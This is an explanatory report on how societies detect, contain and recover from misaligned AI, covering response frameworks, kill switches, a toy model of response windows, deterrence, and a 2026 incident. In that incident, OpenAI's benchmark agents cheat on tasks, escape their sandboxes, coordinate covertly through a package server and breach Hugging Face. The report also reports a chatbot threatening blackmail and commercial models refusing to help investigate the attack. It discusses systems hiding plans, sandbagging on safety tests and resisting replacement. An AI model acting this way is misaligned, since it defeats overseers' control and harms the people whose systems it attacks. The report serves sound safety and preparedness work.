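# How societies can detect, stop and withstand misaligned AI

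## What counts as losing control of an AI system, and how a response unfolds

Researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for situations in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep operating and nobody can direct or stop them. Most work on this danger is about prevention. Developers try to build systems that do what people intend, and they test those systems before release. A much smaller, newer field studies what a society can do once prevention has failed. People have to notice that a system is out of control and decide that the evidence justifies acting. Companies or governments then have to cut the system off from the computing, networks and money it depends on, while hospitals and food supplies keep running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the papers most directly about this subject had appeared within the previous year,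 and his framework supplies many of the categories a newcomer needs.

### Models, agents and misalignment

A modern AI system is built around a model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers or more, called weights. Programmers don't write the weights; a training process adjusts them little by little until the model scores well on its tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this is one reason developers cannot fully predict what a model will do (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, whatever happens to the original. Some developers publish the file, and a model released this way is called an open-weights model. The developer cannot recall the file afterwards.

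An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions as well as answer questions. It breaks a task into steps, runs code or browses websites, hands parts of the work to other agents, and carries on when something goes wrong.

A model is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being right. Second, a model can draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Neither case requires malice or an inner life. In this literature, an AI system's "goals"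 are patterns in what it does.

A misaligned AI system can still be under human control. An early version of one leading chatbot unexpectedly told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them, but its operator could still change it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only when nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many different kinds of task) any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the second condition as "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording includes events from which a society could recover, though with terrible losses, and nearly all response planning concerns those events.

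Such a scenario can happen only if a system is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as one where it has access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system that actively works against attempts to control it is called a rogue AI, whether or not it succeeds.

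### The stages of a response

Suppose an agent copies its own weights from a developer's data centre to rented servers elsewhere. An engineer notices unusual network traffic (detection). Her colleagues confirm that the traffic came from the agent copying its weights, not from a backup job or a human thief (verification). The cloud company shuts off the rented servers so that the copies cannot act or spread (containment). Investigators then track down the remaining copies and fix the security flaw that the agent used, so that the servers can safely be turned back on (neutralisation). Everyone involved then repairs the damage (recovery).

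Gruetzemacher takes these stages from how organisations handle ordinary cyberattacks. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In NIST's replacement for that guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide divides the work into six functions. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, and Govern, Identify and Protect prepare for it. The old phases fit into the new functions with little loss, so relying on the 2012 edition does not weaken Gruetzemacher's scheme.

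He makes verification a separate stage, whereas NIST treats it as part of an incident handler's job. The stakes explain the difference, because a false alarm about a break-in may lose a company an afternoon, but one about a rogue AI may lead a government to cut off a country's internet. Nelson and colleagues also advise organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, which is harder when someone else owns the equipment.

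The response time is the total time that four of the stages take: detection, verification, authorisation and containment. A response works only if it fits within the response window, which runs from the first sign that someone could notice to the point after which nobody can regain control. The preparation window is longer. It opens when people foresee a dangerous capability, or first see it, and closes when that capability is widespread or out of control.

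### Costly or impossible, adversary or accident

Following the definition, Gruetzemacher's taxonomy first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the first group, responders need a plan for containment, neutralisation and recovery. An example is an agent that has just escaped its developer and still runs on a few identifiable servers. In the second group, a response plan is useless by definition. His examples of this group involve a system that gains a decisive advantage over humanity, for instance through a genetically engineered pathogen.

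The second category is useful because its boundary can move. If every large power station has a physical shutdown that humans operate and no cyberattack can bypass, some scenarios that would have been irreversible become reversible, though still ruinous. Moving that boundary is one purpose of resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to limit harm, keep working and recover. (Societal adaptation is broader and means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread.) The argument depends on physical and mathematical limits holding even against a system far more intelligent than its opponents. Gruetzemacher takes that premise from work at RAND, an American research institute, and concedes that nobody has yet listed the safeguards needed.

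His second division applies only to the costly cases. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works to undermine human control. The standard example is a power-seeking agent that resists shutdown. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems interact. For example, many trading or energy-management agents might compete for the same resource so quickly that they drain it before any human can step in, even though none of them has a goal that conflicts with human control.

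### Why an adversary and an accident need different brakes

Breaking the link between the systems that are driving one another stops an accident of that kind. A circuit breaker, installed beforehand, does this automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and operators reset it quickly once they have found the fault. Stock exchanges halt trading this way, power grids disconnect sections when the frequency strays, and nuclear reactors shut down in an emergency.

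A circuit breaker that resets quickly helps an adversary, because a rogue system can adapt to the limit, stay just below it, or lie low until the breaker resets. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, first isolating the system, then disrupting networks, then shutting down infrastructure. Each harsher step needs approval from a higher level, and each stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting a step early would return responders to where they were before containment, possibly with dormant copies of the system still in place. This escalation ladder comes from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who saw it as a way to signal resolve to an enemy. Gruetzemacher uses it to keep measures proportionate and properly authorised.

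Circuit breakers are also easier to prepare than an escalation ladder. Companies and regulators could install them now with fairly little political opposition because similar devices already exist, whereas an escalation ladder needs the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security.

A breaker may be attacked or fail. Gruetzemacher's rule is that a compromised breaker should default to disconnection rather than continued operation, just as railway air brakes clamp when the pressure drops. However, this lets anyone who can tamper with the breaker cause an outage, which is tolerable only where people can manage for a while without whatever it disconnects. He adds that systems should come back in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a reset, which gives some protection if what looked like an accident was something worse.

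Responders could confuse an accident with an attack. In one of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios, deeply embedded AI systems fall into coordinated behaviour that looks like an attack, though no system is pursuing a strategy. Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident will reset the breaker and release the adversary, while those who make the opposite mistake will keep essential systems shut down unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he offers no method for telling the two apart. Breakers also don't suit every accident. He counts "slow capture" as one, in which people come to depend on AI systems over years and forget how to manage without them, and this happens too gradually to trip a breaker.

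### Three classes of severity

Both kinds of response come in three strengths, which Gruetzemacher sorts by how much critical infrastructure responders have to restrict.

| Class | Restriction on infrastructure | Measures against an adversary | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human checkpoints |
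| 1 | Substantial | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher's example of Class 0 is an agent in one data centre that writes malware and releases it through flaws unknown to the software's makers. Staff notice the agent and terminate it. The malware may still do a lot of damage, but the incident remains Class 0 because the classes are based on the response rather than the harm. A Class 1 incident might involve copies of an agent running in several cloud regions, which authorities would have to close or cut off from the network. He expects few cases in between, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. Class 2 is for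 a powerful system so entrenched that humans are about to lose their power to decide anything. Cutting the electricity would then be the lesser evil, even though it would disrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people.

The threshold for each class should roughly equal the damage its measures would cause. He therefore thinks automatic breakers are mostly unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He makes an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case loss of control has already incapacitated the people who would give the order.

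Class 0 fits awkwardly with Gruetzemacher's starting definition, in which control is "extremely costly" to regain, because it includes incidents that a developer could stop trivially and without outside help. Emergency plans are most likely to be used for Class 0 incidents. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also matter most at this level. Gruetzemacher thinks that without significant regulation, only they are likely to stop an adversarial incident from growing past Class 0.

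### What a system needs to keep running

A kill switch, in this field, is any prepared means of stopping a system or cutting it off from what it needs. It is seldom a single button. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies", roughly in order of the collateral damage from switching each one off:

- data centres, where the model runs
- networks, which connect its copies to each other and to the world
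- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the factories that make hardware and other goods
- power generation and distribution

A system operating worldwide would need all five, though only some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. Every kill switch targets one of the five, directly or indirectly. Money is not one of them, but a system that rents its servers has to pay for them, so freezing its accounts can cut off its access to the data centre.

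Class 1 measures assume that the system depends on infrastructure authorities can find and control. But a capable adversary might have spread to home computers and other consumer devices. Responders might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which causes most of the collateral damage in Gruetzemacher's scenarios.

### Rival definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draw the boundaries differently in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They rate events by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.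 Most of what Gruetzemacher plans for is bounded. His scheme would class a future in which humanity survives but is permanently marginalised as impossible to reverse. That future has no clear place in their scheme, because they set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. They also hold that a plain malfunction could set off a loss of control, so emergency plans would still be necessary if researchers solved alignment.

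Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, define loss of control by its conditions. Gruetzemacher summarizes these as misalignment, corrigibility (whether people can still correct the system) and empowerment (how much the system is in a position to do). This kind of definition is attractive for monitoring because all three conditions can be present before any harm occurs.

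Some definitions are much wider. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot which bypasses one of its own restrictions is technically a loss of control event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

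The choice of definition affects when an alarm goes off. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The strict definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids false alarms better than most, but it depends on how costly it is to regain control, which nobody can know when the first odd log entry appears. A response team therefore has to act on earlier and weaker evidence than the definition requires.

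## How the time available decides what resilience is worth

People who favour spending on resilience often argue that a society may have a long time to respond to a misaligned AI system. A response succeeds only if it takes less time than the system needs to put itself beyond reach. Resilience measures speed up the response or slow down the system. For example, a cloud company that has rehearsed a shutdown carries it out faster, and a system that cannot seize power stations remotely takes longer to get beyond reach. On this argument, resilience is worth its cost wherever the time available is long enough for either effect to change the outcome.

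The premises are hard to dispute, but people disagree about how long W is likely to be. The disagreement is confused because "a long time" can mean a long response window or a long preparation window. A government that wants to replace the control systems in its power stations needs years and has to finish before the incident starts, so that work depends on the preparation window. An engineer who has just spotted an escaped agent has only the response window, which might be an afternoon.

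Slow AI progress lengthens the preparation window. It doesn't directly lengthen the response window, since a sufficiently capable system could act just as fast in 2045 as in 2027, but work done beforehand changes R and W when an incident happens. So someone can expect a slow decade followed by very fast incidents and still favour resilience, provided somebody does the work during that decade.

### A toy model

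The following model is an invented illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Suppose W varies at random from one incident to the next and follows an exponential distribution with mean m. In other words, the window has the same chance of closing on any given day, however long it has already been open. The chance that a response of length R finishes in time is then

P(W > R) = exp(−R/m).

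Now suppose a society halves its response time, from 20 days to 10.

| Mean window, m | Success when R is 20 days | Success when R is 10 days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 2 in a billion | about 1 in 22,000 | almost nothing |
| 20 days | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 200 days | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

A faster response helps most when the window W and the response time R are of similar size, because both responses come too late when windows are very short, and even the slow one usually works when they are very long. The value of saving one day is (1/m) exp(−R/m), which is largest when the average window m equals R. Since the chance of responding in time depends only on the ratio R/m, doubling the average window helps exactly as much as halving the response time.

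Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. If each row has a one-third chance, the overall chance of success is 42% with the slow response and 52% with the fast one, and more than four-fifths of that gain comes from the middle row. So resilience can be worth building even if W is unlikely to be long, provided there is a reasonable probability that W and R are comparable.

A large enough cut in response time helps even in the top row, where the average window is one day. Going from 20 days to 10 is useless, but a one-hour response succeeds 96% of the time.

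The model leaves out several things that matter, and most of them make the outlook worse. It assumes that the window, while it is open, has the same chance of closing each day, which is probably wrong for an adversary. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a brief phase when a capable system is independent of its developer but still runs on identifiable computers and networks. The phase ends once the system has built up spare copies elsewhere. That is more like a deadline than a random event, and near a deadline a few days can decide the outcome. If W were always 15 days, cutting R from 20 days to 10 would turn certain failure into certain success.

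An adversary can also shorten W by hiding its preparations. W starts at the first sign that someone could notice, and hiding delays that sign without delaying the end of the window. Hiding also slows detection, which lengthens R. R and W are therefore negatively correlated, and the systems that leave the least time are likely to take the longest to catch. A company that measured its response time on clumsy systems would underestimate R for a capable one.

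The model also leaves out false alarms. The easiest way to shorten R is to skip verification, but a society that did so would sometimes shut down hospitals' computers in response to a false alarm. The incidents of 2026 provide some measured values of R, but nobody has measured W, because no known incident has led to a permanent loss of control.

### Why the windows might be long

Much of the optimism is based on how slowly institutions adopt new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that many things delay the economic effects of a new AI capability. Companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work, and regulators have to allow it. Kapoor and Narayanan use this to explain why mass unemployment has not followed each new model. They say that an attacker can skip organisational adoption, and they don't use the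 argument to claim that attacks will be slow.

For attacks, they rely on the balance between offence and defence. Their main example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became mostly a defensive technology, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For a while teenagers could take major shopping sites and search engines offline, but the internet survived through better patching, safer browsers and payments to people who reported flaws, without restrictions on who could own a computer.

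A misaligned AI system resembles the attacker in that it needs nobody's permission to begin. But taking over and staying in control is a bigger job than a cyberattack. It probably requires robots, factories and electricity that keep running without human help, and the physical economy changes slowly. Slow adoption therefore lengthens W to the extent that a takeover needs those things, but it adds very little if the system can do irreversible damage with a pathogen.

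Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses his criticism on that last possibility. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 spreads factories across the world for about three months in 2030. It then releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

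In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives its leading AI system nearly unlimited powers but leaves everybody else's defences unchanged. Medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029, so he argues that people would also have much better air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, tests that detect unknown viruses in the air, and ways to strengthen immunity. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He also argues that if the strongest AI system could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors and lamps by then.

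He makes a similar case about computer security. In the short run, an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finding tool would find many bugs. If such tools are widely available, developers will run them before releasing their code, and the bugs that remain will mostly be in software that nobody's life depends on.

Buterin's reply depends on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must be in charge of physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Buterin also admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline, and that his arguments are stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. His reply is therefore mainly about the preparation window. Filters and virus sensors would lengthen W in 2030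 only if someone had installed them earlier, for instance in 2028.

### The adaptation buffer, and how long it lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of preparation time an "adaptation buffer". It is the period when people already know what a capability will let attackers do, but attackers don't yet have it. The buffer exists because training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper. A capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

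That fall in cost is also why she doubts that governments can keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch only enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Developers can make the buffer end later by holding back a model's weights for a while, and researchers can make it start earlier by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. Toner would use the time to help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment. These are all forms of what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation.

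The buffer is one of the few quantities in this debate that people can roughly measure, by checking how long open-weights models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability; its earlier estimate was three. The lag seems longer for cyber skills, which matter more here. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer Epoch analysis from October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weights model on cyber tasks, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

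Other measurements give similar lags. The British government's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate cyber tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, and the institute is less confident in it because it had fewer of these tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) placed one leading open model 93 days behind the closed frontier and another 177 days behind.

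These figures could be off in either direction, though most of the known biases make the buffer look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The non-profit Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that few people have the hardware to run these models. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. One of the largest, Kimi K3, needs 64 or more specialised chips in Mozilla's setup. That requirement would stop a hobbyist, but perhaps not a rogue system with money to rent servers.

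Four to seven months is enough time to patch software and warn hospitals, but not nearly enough to rebuild a power grid's control systems. Slow work like that has to start from forecasts, before the capability exists. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the same lesson from the same numbers, arguing that if restricting access gains only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into resilience.

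A more basic limitation of the lag is that it provides no buffer if the first owner's own system escapes. The lag measures how long a known capability takes to spread from its first owner to everyone else, and that system has the capability from the start. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI and did not have to wait for anyone to publish weights. Toner says that her argument is about human misuse, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people. The buffer helps most against later systems with the same capability and against criminals who run copies.

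### Why the windows might be short

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to cause human extinction, thinks a society might have no time to respond. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance says that a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm governments yet mild enough to survive, is not guaranteed. Models may deliberately underperform on safety tests, and their abilities may grow faster than researchers can design new tests. MIRI also doubts that defence can keep up, because bioweapons are easier to make than to defend against. It therefore wants a halt to frontier AI development, and an international "off switch" prepared in advance because building one could take years.

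MIRI considers the top row of the toy model most likely, because a system that plans to resist has strong reason to behave well until it can win. If it hides its plans successfully, people will notice the first sign of them when little time is left to respond.

*AI 2027* may include a fairly long early window for stopping misaligned AI, although it is often read as an example of a window lasting hours, which is how long the final attack takes. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the fictional company OpenBrain decides in late 2027 that its AI systems are aligned, and takes everything that happens afterwards as confirmation. By 2030 it has trusted them for over two years. If so, people missed the early window because they never finished verifying whether the systems were aligned, and faster shutdown equipment would not have helped them.

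Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. His objection is about who would do the preparing. As he remembers it, the scenario leaves this open, but he pictures the leading AI companies absorbing, merging with or crushing their rivals during 2028. The AI systems that the defences are meant to guard against would then build nearly all the sensors, filters and vaccines. They could spend heavily on impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop them.

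The researcher Tom Davidson, commenting on the same page, suggested that OpenBrain's staff ask the AI system for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own fifty, and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo expected this check to convince some of the staff, but too few for the company to act. People already disagree about which projects a well-meaning AI company should fund, so many would take an omission for an honest difference of opinion. When another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pressed him, Kokotajlo accepted that the check might have a substantial effect if the whole company distrusted its AI. That seems right, but it means that defence depends on the company suspecting its AI before it has proof.

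They also disagreed about how large a lead is too large. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. Davidson thought a six-month delay "seems fine", because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

Part of this dispute is about growth rates. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if every AI system improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays fixed. If growth itself speeds up, he said, the leader pulls away, and a sudden leap is the worst case. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a model six months ahead can manage tasks about twice as long. If the doubling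 time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Task length is a crude measure of power, but a six-month lead can clearly be a small advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast AI is improving.

Davidson's argument holds even if software grows quickly, as long as factories and robots remain slow to build, but it fails if the leader can use the six months to find a route that doesn't need them. The disagreement about W is mostly about whether the leader can do this, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

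### Closing the easy routes and automating the response

One reply to the pessimists is to take away the quickest paths to takeover, so that a misaligned system must use slower and riskier ones. Gruetzemacher suggests, for instance, that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that humans control, with the check built into the hardware so that no software can override it. Responders could then stop the robots by ceasing to renew the authorisation, without having to find and disable each one. Once someone had decided to act, R for robots could shrink to little more than the renewal interval.

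An AI system without easy technical routes would have to use methods such as persuasion, which might fail or lead someone to report it. Buterin's slogan for closing off those routes is "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo also prefers protecting potential victims where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody could armour the whole population. He adds that protection alone may not be enough. Even if France's power grid resisted every hacking attempt, the country would still lose to a robot army built in the United States and China.

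Closing routes is slow and uses up the preparation window. It also works only against routes people have thought of, and the commenter Abram Demski expects a superintelligent system to find a better plan than any that humans can list. This is a fair worry, but closing the known routes can still help, because a system forced onto a worse plan will usually need more time to carry it out, which gives responders longer to act.

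Automation addresses the other side of the inequality by shortening the response. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide. Circuit breakers halt a system without waiting for human verification and authorisation, and in the toy model the time saved could be enough even in the one-day case. But they can't recover time lost because a system never crossed the threshold that triggers them. Automation therefore helps most with fast accidents, which show up in the measurements at once, and little against the patient, hidden adversary that MIRI worries about.

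### Would resilience deter a misaligned system?

Buterin and Gruetzemacher go further and argue that an AI system may never attack if it cannot be confident of winning. Buterin thinks a high probability of even partial failure could discourage a system that already holds a powerful position. Gruetzemacher argues that the threat of containment must also be credible. A government is unlikely to cut the power if doing so would starve its own population, and a capable system will predict that. Stockpiled food and backup supplies make the threat credible, so they would help to deter an attack even if nobody ever used them.

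A simple calculation shows what the claim needs. Let p be the system's own estimate of its chance of success. Let T be how highly it values a successful takeover, F a failed one, and Q carrying on without attacking. It gains by attacking if pT + (1 − p)F is greater than Q, which means

p > (Q − F)/(T − F).

Suppose T is 100 and F is 0. A system that is doing well under human control, with Q at 60, attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If resilience lowers its estimate from 90% to 30%, deterrence works.

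AI companies often replace their models. A system whose developer plans to replace it next month with a model that has different goals has little to lose by attacking, so its Q might be 5. It will then attack if its chance of success is over 5%, and the same investment in resilience makes no difference to its decision. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system that expects replacement may take significant risks. Harsher containment doesn't solve this problem, because the worst that responders can do to such a system is roughly what was going to happen to it anyway.

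The calculation suggests working on Q as well as p. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson argued that people could offer misaligned systems deals, such as resources in return for exposing other systems' plots. He thought humans had an advantage because they can bind themselves through courts and contracts, whereas AI systems plotting together would have to trust the promises of other deceptive systems. Finnveden favoured trying this but doubted it would reliably prevent a takeover. A system with unlimited appetite might want a large share of all future resources, and humans seem unlikely to make a credible offer of that much. A system content with less would be easier to satisfy. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any bargain with a superintelligence would be worthless because people could not verify or enforce it.

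Deterrence also requires the system to know about the defences and judge them accurately. An overconfident system will attack a well-defended society and do great harm before it loses. If there are many AI systems, deterrence has to work on every one. It has no effect on accidents, because no system is deciding whether to attack. The case for deterrence is also theoretical. Gruetzemacher and Buterin offer arguments for it but no experiment in which better defences changed an AI system's behaviour.

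Even when deterrence works, the system is still just as misaligned and has a reason to stay quiet until its odds improve. The delay is valuable if people use it to find the system or strengthen their defences. If they take the lack of an attack as proof that nothing is wrong, as OpenBrain does in Kokotajlo's story, the attack will come later, from a stronger system, and they will have less time to respond.

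## How long detection and response took in the incidents of 2026

The toy model used invented response times, but a series of incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026 provides some real ones. The series included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and left out many of the safeguards it applies to its commercial models, to measure the agents' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks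 and instead looked for ways to cheat. Some reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

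### Warnings before the attack

The message board's predecessor began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file that its task was missing. Others found the note and began leaving their own. On 26 May agents first used the server to reach the internet. At about the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

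On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to pass messages and move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept control of the server for another eight days, and OpenAI discovered the full extent of that control only because the agents overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July.

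The response to the outage was quick. Responders took the server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents still tended to look for others. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI lifted containment before neutralising the threat.

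Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should" have.

### From the break-in to the last shutdown

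On 9 July agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July agents extracted secret data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

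Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to Dubach, who draws on a later and more detailed report from Hugging Face, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect and stop the intrusion. An AI system that sorts real threats from routine security alerts raised the alarm. The company's fixes include alerts that reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

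AI also sped up the verification. Hugging Face used language models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, which it ran on its own computers. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

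Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July because agents were attacking the company's internal research systems. According to OpenAI, this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. At 00:55 the next morning, almost 13 hours after the alarm, responders deleted an administrator account that the agents had created.

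On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an intruder in its systems had used them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the intrusion. The company said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

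In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the intrusion of 19 July. But the sentence follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack itself, when Hugging Face had stopped it six days before OpenAI's alarm.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut the sandboxes off from outside networks. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. So OpenAI needed ten days from the alarm to find and stop every version it knew of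 on its own computers. It spent some of that time widening the shutdown after the immediate danger had passed, but copies of an escaped system would presumably be harder to find than these versions were.

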